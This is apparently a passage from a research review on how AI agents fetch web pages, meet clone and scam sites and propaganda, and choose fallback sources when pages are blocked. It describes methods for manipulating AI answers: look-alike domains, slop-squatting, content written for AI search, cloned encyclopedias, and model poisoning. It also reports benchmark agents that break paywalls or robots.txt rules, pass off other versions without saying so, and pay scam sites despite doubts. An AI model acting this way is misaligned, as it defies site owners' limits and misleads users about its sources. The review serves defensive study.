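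### ChatGPT's fetcher on one small site

Chen and colleagues chose their own questions, so their tests don't show which pages fetchers visit when people ask their own. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied this on glasp.co, a site they run that gives many YouTube videos a page each. Some pages have an article based on the video and others are empty. The study covers tens of thousands of pages that ChatGPT-User fetched between 27 October and 23 November 2026.

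They had noticed earlier that ChatGPT-User seemed to fetch pages without articles more often, and they predicted that it would also return to those pages more. But after adjusting for earlier fetches and the age of the video, they found that it returned to pages without articles at 0.84 times the rate for pages with articles.

That doesn't show that ChatGPT-User avoids empty pages. Counting every fetch, not only the repeats, raised the ratio to 0.96. Among pages fetched at least four times in the two weeks before the study, the ratio was 1.14, with a margin of error that includes 1, or no difference. The company had also withdrawn many articles partly because AI assistants weren't requesting them, so the empty pages were already less in demand. The safest reading is that having an article made little clear difference to how often the fetcher came back.

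Having an article made more difference to visits by people. They followed AI assistants' links to pages with articles about 2.4 times as often as to empty pages (1.7 to 2.7 times, depending on the measure). This is also only a correlation, because the company chose which videos got articles based largely on demand.

About 58% of the fetched pages had no recorded visit from Google's or Bing's search crawler in the previous three to four weeks. The pages may still be in those search indexes, but any indexed copy could be weeks old. An assistant that relied on such a copy could miss recent changes on small sites like this one, which is a reason to fetch the live page.

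The company's founders studied their own site, using a plan that nobody outside can check, and four weeks on one site can't represent the web. The log also records fetches rather than questions. If OpenAI keeps each page for half an hour, as it did in Chen and colleagues' tests, ten people could ask about the same video in that time and the log might show only one fetch.

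## How do clone sites feed false information to AI agents?

A *clone site* imitates the site of a real publisher or shop under a different domain. An agent can fetch its pages without any error, so checks for dead, blocked or empty pages won't catch it. The operator may want to steal card details and passwords, or to get people and AI systems to repeat a false story.

### How an impostor gets into an answer

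The simplest method is to use a look-alike domain name. In June 2026 the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. According to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), the first link in one of Copilot's answers led to userportal.wellfargoss.com, which copied the login page of the bank Wells Fargo. This was a *phishing* page, one that imitates a real page to steal passwords. When asked "What is the official Kohl's website?", an AI search tool recommended a fake shop. Both companies have real websites, so AI tools can link to a fake site even when the real one is available.

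A clone on a lapsed domain is harder to spot because it uses the original site's address. Once a fraudster has registered a closed shop's domain, every old link to the shop leads to the fraudster's site, and the address may also be in a model's training data.

A model can also invent the address. When Netcraft ran a similar test in 2025, 34% of the websites in the answers didn't belong to the brand in the question. The problem then was mostly unclaimed and parked domains that the models had made up. A fraudster who can guess which addresses models tend to invent can register them in advance, which is known as *slop-squatting*. Netcraft expects fraudsters to rely less on this and more on *generative engine optimisation*, which means writing pages so that AI search tools will pick them. It cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam,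 but techniques designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers.

Adverts can also lead agents to clone sites. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents an advert at the top of Google's results whose landing page redirected to another domain after about a second. That domain hosted a fake Aldi shop selling a television on wheels, a product that the supermarket chain didn't stock, according to Google's own AI summary. An agent that checked only the address in the advert would have missed the redirect.

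### The Russell & Bromley clones

The best-known case involves Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration (a form of insolvency) in January 2026. The clothing chain Next absorbed it, which left no official Russell & Bromley site, though customers were probably still searching for one, as Anna Jones of the scam-checking service Ask Silver pointed out.

Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* reports that ChatGPT recommended fraudulent sites, such as therussellbromleyofficial.com, when asked for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags". Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) reported on 8 June that clones of Russell & Bromley and the homeware chain Dunelm had appeared as sources for ChatGPT's shopping recommendations.

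National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, warned jointly with Ask Silver that the clones take payment for products that never arrive and receive hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. They didn't say in the warning how Ask Silver counted those visitors or how many of them lost money.

The warning's title, *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, makes a much stronger claim. *Poisoning* a model means planting malicious documents in its training data so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. National Trading Standards cites as evidence a 2025 paper by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, which found that a fairly small number of documents can plant a hidden weakness even in a large model. This finding predates the Russell & Bromley case and concerns what attackers could do, and Jones likewise said only that poisoning was possible.

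Ordinary retrieval could explain everything that Ask Silver observed. ChatGPT searches the web, the brand's own site had gone, and a clone full of Russell & Bromley product names would match a search for Russell & Bromley bags. ChatGPT also displayed the clones as sources, as it does with pages it finds by searching. Any clone made to exploit the closure had only about five months to get into a model's training data before the June reports, whereas a search index can pick up a new site much sooner. Retrieval is also easy to manipulate. Netcraft recounts that in February 2026 a journalist published a single page on his own website calling him the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, and several major AI search tools repeated the claim.

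Asking the same model about Russell & Bromley bags with web search turned off could help show whether the clones come from its training data or from retrieval. If the clones still appeared in its answers, they would probably be in the training data, but if they appeared only with search on, retrieval would be enough to explain them. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The source affects the remedy, because a search company can quickly drop a bad site from its index, while a poisoned model may need retraining.

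### How often assistants link to impostors

The largest count comes from Podqi, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells brands a service against the kinds of site it counted. Stanford Law School's *Podqi* describes the company's business as automated monitoring, takedown and compensation for infringements of intellectual property.

In September 2026 Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions included "Does [brand] ship internationally?" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

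Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the user about it. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its risky answers, the highest rate of the three services. If each service gave about the same number of risky answers, ChatGPT must have produced most of the warnings, and the other two warned in only a few percent of theirs.

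Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, and that about 9% contained a risky site. Together with the 57%, this means an assistant recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers.

Besides clones, Podqi's count of "risky" sites included sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains that a fraudster might buy later. It also included sites that the assistant had mentioned only to warn against them. Some of the questions asked for alternative sellers, which made links to shops outside the brand's control more likely. The 9% is therefore too high as an estimate of how often an assistant leads a shopper to a working clone.

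Risky links were more common where there was probably less genuine material for a search to find, as with Russell & Bromley. Questions about international delivery and regional sites produced risky links in 16% of answers, and the assistants sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and vouched for its goods. Answers about well-known brands contained risky links about half as often as answers about smaller ones.

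The share of risky answers also fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within the same month. Because it changed so quickly, neither figure is a dependable guide to what the assistants do now. Google and OpenAI told reporters they were still improving their protection against deceptive sites, and Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests.

Netcraft found a much lower rate, with malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. The answers contained 20,706 links, about seven each, of which 0.28% were malicious. The 0.28% figure is closer to the risk for a person who clicks one link at random, while 1.7% is closer to the risk for an agent that opens every link in an answer. Netcraft asked only about major brands and counted only harmful sites, which probably accounts for much of the gap with Podqi. Netcraft also sells protection against online fraud. Neither company measured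 how many people followed the links.

### What agents do on a fraudulent site

Wu and colleagues tested what happens once an agent is on a fraudulent site. They rebuilt 363 reported scam sites, in 26 languages, on their own machines, because real scam sites close quickly and an agent on one could give money to a criminal. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way, to check that an agent that avoided the scams wasn't refusing everything.

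Each task gives the agent an ordinary request that ends in a *final action*, such as a payment or a login. Before that action, the site displays a *key red flag*. In one task, the agent has to book a rental, and the site requires a $150 deposit, paid to a private owner. The red flag is a term stating that the deposit won't count towards the rent. The researchers recorded an agent as deceived if it took the final action, even if it had voiced doubts, and recorded the scam as detected if the agent stopped and warned the user.

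In a separate run, the same models were asked directly whether each site was a scam. The table gives the results, with a column for the 120 sites whose key red flag was posing as another brand or merchant.

| Model | Deceived, all scam sites | Deceived, brand imitations | Recognised scams when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 12% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 13% | 88% |
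| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 12% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 14% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 16% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 25% | 98% |

All six agents completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so they weren't just overcautious. When asked directly, they identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them as scams. In 220 of the 492 runs that ended in deception, the agent mentioned a specific risk but went ahead, often citing the user's request as its reason. The agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

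The URL had little influence on whether clone sites deceived the agents. When the researchers hid the URL from three of the models, deception rose by 2 percentage points and detection fell by 2. Only 3.2% of the agents' warnings relied on the URL alone. Two of the models had permission to consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 runs.

This is especially worrying for clones, because the URL may be the only visible difference between a good copy and the original. Every scam site in the test had a red flag on the page, but the researchers had to add it to about half of them because those sites originally hid the fraud until after payment. A copy of the shop's returns page with a different parcel address would contain no such clue. An agent that judges a site by its text could do much worse on that page than the scores in the table. However, the 2-point effect is an average over all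 kinds of scam, and hiding the URL may matter more for brand imitations.

Adding a sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites might be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details, reduced deception by 24 percentage points. On payment tasks, deception fell from 34% to 2%. Completion of legitimate tasks dropped by only 3 points. A similar instruction had not helped with truncated data in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, probably because the truncated data, unlike the scam pages, contained no signs of the problem. If so, a warning would help less against an exact clone.

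ScamWorld can't show how often agents end up on such sites, because each test starts with the agent already there. It also measures only payments and logins, so it doesn't cover an agent that just reads a false returns period and reports it. Such an agent never reaches a final action at which it might stop. None of the six models tested is among the strongest now available.

### Copied encyclopedias and borrowed newspapers

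Some impostors copy news outlets and reference works to gain influence instead of money. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) investigates a team of Russian propagandists who publish fake content under the names of real foreign news outlets. Western journalists call the team Doppelgänger.

The 2026 reports about copies of Wikipedia are based on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a proposal for a reference site for Armenia, "cloned" from Wikipedia. The operators would raise the site's search ranking and insert Russia-friendly claims into its most-read pages. The proposal is dated 14 April, less than two months before Armenia's election. A plan for Germany listed 200,000 pages as already created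 and set monthly targets of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms with them.

In InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes the approach as an attempt to break search engines by flooding them with pages that link to one another. An agent that looks for a second source to confirm a claim may find another page from the same operator.

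The leaked files are good evidence of intent but not of success. Bloomberg reporters found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, created in January, which their hosting company had recently suspended. The campaign had targeted Armenia's prime minister, who won the election easily. Baker and Bengani don't identify any AI answer that a copied encyclopedia changed, and an agency that makes its money from such projects has reason to exaggerate its output to clients.

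Tests of related propaganda give mixed results. In 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, examined the Pravda network, about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and similar material. These sites seem to serve the same purpose as clones, getting into AI answers, though most are not clones themselves. Ten chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*.

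NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a newer test. In July, researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They also left a false story unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the links.

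In one failure in that test, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, and it replied that the claim came from a report by the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did not say until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A search of Le Point's website might have exposed the fake.

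An October 2026 test had a much worse result. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about *data voids*, topics on which Kremlin-aligned sites publish and mainstream outlets have written little or nothing. GDI examined 128 answers from each model. Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

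"Repeated" includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to that question ranged from denying the claim to stating it as fact.

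The NPR and GDI results are compatible because they cover different kinds of topic. NPR's stories had spread widely enough for NewsGuard to write fact-checks about them, so a search could find a rebuttal. GDI chose topics where a search was likely to find only the propaganda. A brand without a website also leaves a data void, and the Russell & Bromley clones benefited from it. An impostor seems to have the best chance where the genuine source is missing, so an agent should be more suspicious of an unfamiliar site if it is the only one with an answer.

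Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough to change the answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13). With so few answers, GDI couldn't rule out a real effect. A plausible explanation is that sites not on the list had repeated the same claims.

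### Checking the address

Before an agent opens a web address, software can compare it with a list of genuine ones. The usual measure of similarity is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. For example, "amazom" is one edit from "amazon".

Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026), in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, describe a working check of this kind, which they built for links in emails. It has four steps:

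1. Reduce the address to its registered domain, so that userportal.wellfargoss.com becomes wellfargoss.com.
2. If the domain is among the 10,000 most popular, accept it.
3. If it is exactly one edit from one of those 10,000, reject it as a misspelling. To save time, the software skips any pair whose lengths differ by more than one character.
4. Look for any of 20 brand names in the parts before the registered domain, as in paypal.example.com, and reject the address if one is there.

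Suppose somebody adds "russellbromley" to the list of genuine names, and the software then checks therussellbromleyofficial.com. The clone's name adds "the" at the front and "official" at the end, which makes it 11 edits away from the brand name. Step 3 rules out a match on the difference in length alone, before the software counts the edits. Step 4 also misses the clone, because the brand name is inside the registered domain rather than in front of it. The address therefore passes all four steps, and only later parts of the system, such as a statistical model of suspicious addresses, could still catch it.

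The same check misses the other clones that National Trading Standards lists, as well as the fake Wells Fargo page.

| Clone's domain | Compared with | What the fraudster changed | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| therussellbromleyofficial.com | russellbromley | Added "the" and "official" | 11 |
| russellbromleyofficials.com | russellbromley | Added "officials" | 9 |
| russellandbromleylondon.com | russellbromley | Added "and" and "london" | 9 |
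| russellbromleyonlineuk.com | russellbromley | Added "onlineuk" | 8 |
| russell-and-bromley.com | russellbromley | Added "and" and two hyphens | 5 |
| duneilmuk.com | dunelm | Added "i" and "uk" | 3 |
| wellfargoss.com | wellsfargo | Moved one "s" and added another | 3 |

Raising the limit from one edit to 11 would catch them all, but the software would also reject most short domains on the web, because any two names of up to 11 letters are within 11 edits of each other.

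A better test would remove hyphens and common additions such as "the", "and", "official", "online", "london" and "uk", then check whether the remaining text is the brand name or one edit away from it. That reduces all five Russell & Bromley addresses to the brand name (if the list also includes "officials"), and duneilmuk to "duneilm", one edit from "dunelm". It still misses wellfargoss. It would also flag legitimate sites, because real companies, fan clubs and resellers register names that end in "uk" or "official", so a flag is best treated as a reason to look further.

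Software that detects clone sites by comparing domain names can miss names that use letters from other alphabets. "Amazon" with a Cyrillic "а" is one edit from the real name if the software compares the characters on the screen. But DNS handles such names in an encoded form that starts with "xn--" and is several characters longer. A program that compares the encoded names will skip the pair because their lengths differ too much.

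All these tests need a genuine address for comparison. Russell & Bromley no longer had one, so every site claiming to be its official shop was false, but an agent could work this out only by learning that the company had closed. If a fraudster buys a closed shop's lapsed domain, the address is identical to the genuine one and will pass a check against an outdated list of popular domains.

A valid encryption certificate doesn't prove that a site is genuine, since a fraudster can get one for a look-alike domain. The issuer typically checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by looking for a specified file on the server or a specified DNS record. Software does this automatically, often within minutes and at no charge. Some certificates also name a company whose legal existence the issuer has checked, but many genuine sites lack such a certificate, so an agent can't treat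 its absence as a sign of fraud. Someone who buys a shop's lapsed domain can get a new certificate for the shop's original address, and the agent's connection to it will be properly encrypted.

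## Can agents find a sound substitute when a source is unavailable?

When an agent meets a dead link or a paywall, it can look for the same content elsewhere, perhaps in an archive or on another site. But it may come back with an old version of the page, a different article with a similar title, or a clone site. A *fallback source* is another copy or version that an agent may use when the first source is unavailable. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language models choose a fallback source when they can't get the page the user asked for.

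### What counts as a sound substitute

Suppose a user links to a journal article behind a paywall and asks how many patients took part in the trial it describes. Under AgentHeal's rule, the right response depends on what else the agent can reach:

1. If there is an exact copy, such as the publisher's PDF in a university's repository, the agent has to answer from it.
2. If there is only another version, such as a *preprint* (a draft the researchers posted online before the journal published the article), the agent may use it but has to say that it is a different version. The preprint might give 398 patients and the final article 412.
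3. If there is neither, the agent has to give no answer and name the barrier, in this case the paywall. If the user could open the page, for example by logging in, the agent has to ask for that.

A *look-alike* never counts as a sound substitute, however plausible the number in it. It might be another paper by the same team with nearly the same title, or a copy of the article on a site with no traceable connection to the publisher.

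The agent also fails if it breaks a site's access rules. It must not solve a test meant for humans, extract text hidden behind a paywall, disguise itself as another program or open a page that robots.txt disallows. Liu and colleagues didn't tell the agents these rules in the main tests, because they expect an agent to respect a site's restrictions by default. Some commercial fetchers would probably not meet that standard. ChatGPT-User, for example, never requested robots.txt in Chen and colleagues' tests.

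The rule suits a user who needs a figure to cite, but it is rather strict for someone who only wants the gist, because an agent fails if it summarises the preprint when an exact copy was available.

### How the test worked

AgentHeal covers nine families of barrier in four categories. Each barrier lasts for the whole task, so trying again never helps.

| Category | Barrier families |
|---|---|
| Changes over time | Pages that have gone or moved; retired addresses and data interfaces; pages that still load but hold outdated or incomplete data |
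| Checks on the visitor | Tests for humans; logins |
| Protected content | Paywalls; rules against robots; legal restrictions, such as blocks on visitors from certain countries |
| Service failures | Limits on the number of requests, and outages |

Most of the tasks take place in a sandbox, an artificial web of 161 sites with its own search engine, publishers, shops and web archive. Liu and colleagues wrote 225 requests, 25 for each family, and built three variants of each request. In the open variant, the requested page works. In the recoverable variant, a barrier blocks the page but a valid copy or version exists somewhere. In the unrecoverable variant, the agent can find only look-alikes or nothing. All three variants use the same wording, so the agent can't tell from the request whether to keep looking or give up.

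Every version and look-alike in the sandbox contains a different invented answer, except for exact copies, which share the original's. If the original article gives 412 patients and another version gives 398, the researchers can tell from the agent's answer which one it used. GPT-6 Luna then judges whether the agent disclosed the substitution and named the right barrier. It is also one of the 13 models, but it agreed with human experts in more than 95% of the cases they checked.

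The sandbox is designed to be hard. Its search engine ranks look-alikes high, and an agent has to use an archive, a scholarly index or a similar service to find a valid source. This takes about four steps on average.

To see how agents cope with real websites, Liu and colleagues also recorded 180 barriers on 121 hosts in October 2026 and replayed them to the models. The barriers included dead links from Wikipedia, paywalled articles with and without open copies, and software repositories closed after takedown notices.

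### How the models did

In the sandbox, the models succeeded on 89.4% of the open tasks on average, but on only 43.7% of the blocked ones.

| Model | Success, page open | Success, page blocked | Found a valid source | Honest when none existed | Broke access rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
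| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 96.4% | 54.9% | 52.0% | 67.1% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 98.0% | 52.7% | 36.9% | 62.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 47.0% | 35.9% | 62.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 97.3% | 46.0% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.7% | 45.8% | 42.7% | 59.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90.2% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 34.9% | 11.1% | 61.8% | 7.3% |
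| Phi-4 | 74.7% | 28.3% | 19.3% | 41.9% | 9.7% |
| MiniMax 3.1 Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7% | 25.8% | 10.2% | 45.3% | 9.8% |
| Average | 89.4% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

Half of the blocked tasks have no valid substitute, so an agent that gave up on every blocked page would score 50% if it always named the barrier correctly and asked for help where the user could give it. Eight of the 13 models scored lower.

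Claude Haiku 5.5 comes fairly close to that strategy. It was honest in 88.0% of the tasks with no valid source, but found one in only 27.6% of the tasks that had one. MiniMax 3.1 Flash kept trying and found valid sources much more often (42.7%), but it responded correctly in only 19.1% of the tasks with no valid source and broke an access rule in 28.7% of tasks. It also performed best of all the models when the page was open, so a developer who tested it only on working pages would not have seen these problems.

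Persistence also takes time. Open tasks took about 3 to 5 steps and recoverable ones 7 to 26, and most models took even more steps on tasks that had no solution. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged more than 37 steps on these, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed below 10.

DeepSeek and Claude Haiku have almost the same overall score, but DeepSeek is more useful to a researcher who will check each source. Claude Haiku is safer for someone who will act on the answer without opening the link, since a missing answer is usually less harmful than a wrong one.

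Finding a valid source wasn't always enough. GPT-6.1 Sol found one in 48.7% of the recoverable tasks, but its overall score implies that it passed only about 33% of them. In the rest, it must have used another version without saying so, or when an exact copy was available. A user would see a real paper by the right researchers, and might never learn that the number came from an earlier draft. (The figures for Qwen3.8 Flash Next can't all be correct, because its overall score implies that it passed more recoverable tasks than it found valid sources for.)

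The models did better on the replayed barriers, with an average success rate of 63.4%. They found a valid source in 70.1% of the recoverable cases, twice the sandbox rate, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 95.5%. Real articles have titles and identifiers that an ordinary search will often match, and nobody had planted decoys in the results. But the models were hardly more honest about dead ends (61.2%, compared with 58.0% in the sandbox), and they broke access rules in more tasks (17.7%, compared with 11.0%). On real barriers, the better models can usually find a substitute if one exists, and the larger problem is how they behave when none does.

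Neither environment measures how often an agent would recover on the live web. The sandbox is deliberately difficult, and the replays include many cases the researchers picked because a substitute existed. None of the 13 models is among the strongest public ones. Newer models tended to score higher overall, so the strongest may do better, but newer or larger models weren't always more honest. Qwen3.8 27B found valid sources four times as often as the older, smaller Qwen3 8B, but it was less honest about dead ends and broke access rules nearly twice as often.

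In Liu and colleagues' tests, a prompt that set out the access rules and explained how to report substitutions and barriers raised DeepSeek's success on blocked tasks from 57.8% to 70.7%. Part of the gain probably comes from the reporting instructions, but DeepSeek also found more valid sources and broke fewer rules. Running it inside Claude Code, a ready-made agent program, without that prompt raised its score only to 59.8%. A paywall is much easier to notice than the truncated data in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, so an agent can tell when the instructions apply. AgentHeal tested the prompt on only one model.

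### How good a substitute is a web archive?

An archive is the natural fallback for a page that has disappeared. The Internet Archive found that 26% of the 5.4 million addresses from Pew's study of link rot were dead, and that it held copies of about six in ten of those. The addresses include news pages, government pages and Wikipedia's references. The Archive's summary gives 15% instead of six in ten, but that is close to the number of dead pages with copies as a share of all pages, dead or alive. If an agent found seven in ten of the available copies, the rate at which the models found substitutes in the replays, it would recover about 43% of dead pages.

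The true figure could be lower. The Internet Archive holds copies of nearly all the pages from the last three years of the sample only because it took in data from Common Crawl, the collection Pew sampled. The count also relied on status codes and on whether a copy existed, and nobody checked what the copies contained. The archive's crawler has trouble with pages that require scripts or logins, or that block bots, so some copies may be as empty as the pages an agent's fetcher receives.

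An archived copy shows the page as it was on one date, which is fine for a court ruling or an old news story. But if the shop at example.com has removed its returns page, a 2023 copy promising thirty-day returns is poor evidence of the policy now. AgentHeal treats an archived snapshot of a removed page as an exact copy, which is reasonable for a fixed document but would be wrong for a question about the shop's current policy. The agent should give the date of the copy and say that the policy may have changed.

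Archives can also alter the pages they store, so an agent that accepts a copy from any archive is trusting the archive as well as the publisher. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that English Wikipedia's editors decided to stop using archive.today, which is unrelated to the Internet Archive, after they discovered that it had tampered with archived pages. Wikipedia had used it almost 700,000 times.

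### Are publishers shutting the archive out?

Many news publishers are trying to limit the Internet Archive's access to their sites. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, an analysis for Nieman Lab, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 382 news sites in May 2026 whose robots.txt barred at least one robot associated with the Internet Archive, up from 241 in January. Local outlets make up 342 of the 382, and the vast majority are American. Some of the increase comes from a wider search, since they added sites and robot names to their list between the two counts.

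Publishers say they fear that AI companies are taking their articles from the archive, but none had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, points out that the New York Times was already blocking one of the archive's robots in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation for the blocking.

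It is harder to tell how many of these sites the archive can no longer save. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, says that one of the robot names Deck and Tameez counted is not a name it uses. He says the same of ia_archiverbot, the name behind a separate count of 23 major news sites in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Barring only an unused name shows that a site objects to archiving but probably doesn't prevent it. Fines Schlumberger explains that since 2017 the Internet Archive has not relied on robots.txt alone to decide what it keeps, and a publisher that wants existing copies removed has to ask.

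Other restrictions are more effective. The Guardian lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the archive's API and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED. An agent would probably look for copies through the API, so a saved Guardian article may look the same to it as one the archive never had. The archive also limits automated use. "The Wayback Machine is built for human readers", Graham says on the Internet Archive's help page, which describes rate limits and monitoring against abuse. The archive's terms permit only scholarship and research, and an assistant that looks up a shop's returns policy for millions of customers would be a poor fit for those terms.

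People also disagree about whether an agent should turn to an archive after a refusal. AgentHeal counts public archives as a legitimate route, and few publishers would object if the page has disappeared. But if a newspaper refuses AI agents and an agent then reads the same article in the Wayback Machine, the agent has used the archive as the back door the newspaper was worried about. If agents do this routinely, more publishers will have a reason to block the archive, and human readers will lose the copies too. After a deliberate refusal, an agent would do better to look for a copy that the publisher has agreed to share, or for another outlet's reporting of the same facts.

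### Repositories, preprints and data interfaces

A university repository is often the best substitute for a paywalled article, because it may hold the same version with the publisher's permission. But in an April 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), 90% of respondents reported frequent visits from aggressive robots, often every week, which caused slowdowns and outages (Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories*). Repositories with such problems were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. In the survey report, *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, Shearer and Walk (2025) warn that defences against these robots also keep out people and harmless programs. Such defences could easily block an agent looking for one article.

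Preprints are usually free and easy to find by title, but they are a different version of the article. Peer review may have changed the sample size, the analysis or the conclusion. These differences will seldom matter for a question about a paper's general method, but they can change the answer to a question about a particular number, so the agent needs to name the version it used.

For current facts, such as a price, an exchange rate or a shop's opening hours, the best substitute is usually an official API, if there is one. It comes from the publisher and returns the present value instead of an old copy. AgentHeal's optional prompt instructs agents to use official APIs or other authoritative sources when a site doesn't allow automated visits. But publishers limit API requests, require keys and retire old addresses, and AgentHeal includes all of these among its barriers. An API also tends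 to cover only part of what a site publishes, so a shop might offer one for its stock levels but not for its returns policy.

An agent should check that what it receives is the data it asked for. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well online merchants' sites serve AI agents, requested two kinds of machine-readable file from 555 sites on 30 September 2026. At 47 of them, at least one request produced a soft 404: a 200 status with something other than the file, nearly always an ordinary web page. Another 12 sites published an llms.txt file, though neither of the study's automated visitors could read their homepages.

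### When the fallback fails too

A second source helps much less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose an agent has two sources for the same fact, and each is unavailable 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If one CDN protects both sources and always blocks the agent from both at once, both are unavailable 20% of the time, the same as with a single source.

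Most pairs of sources will be in between. If each source fails with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is *r*, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the 4% expected if the failures were independent.

No study seems to have measured this correlation for pairs of sources. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports a related comparison, in which a simple client and a windowless browser, both identifying themselves as automated, visited the same homepages. One met a refusal or a challenge at 15.7% of the sites and the other at 19.5%. Both were turned away at 13.7% of the sites, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the refusals had been independent. The correlation is about 0.74. Two separate sources would probably be less closely linked than two visitors to one site, but the result shows that an agent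 gains little by retrying the same site with a different tool. Switching to a browser worked better in Zhang's tests, but Zhang's requests looked like those of an ordinary Chrome user.

A site's defences can also stop archives from saving the copies an agent would fall back on. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory cites a report that the Internet Archive can no longer save pages from MIT Press, a large open-access publisher, because Cloudflare blocks it. An agent that Cloudflare also blocks from MIT Press would then find no recent copy in the archive. Older copies should remain, so the newest pages are the most likely to have no archived copy.

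Checking archives besides the Internet Archive doesn't help much. WS-DL's *The Wayback Machine is now much larger than the sum of all* (2025) looked up 4,116 news stories from Al Jazeera's Arabic and English sites, Al Arabiya and Arab News. About 45% had no archived copy anywhere. Of the 2,269 that did, the Internet Archive held all but six, while all the other archives together held 108. An agent that checks half a dozen archives therefore still depends almost entirely on the Internet Archive. Fines Schlumberger says the organisation takes in about $27 million a year and faces a lawsuit from the record industry. The sample covers only four outlets owned by Arab companies, and national archives may do better on their own countries' news.

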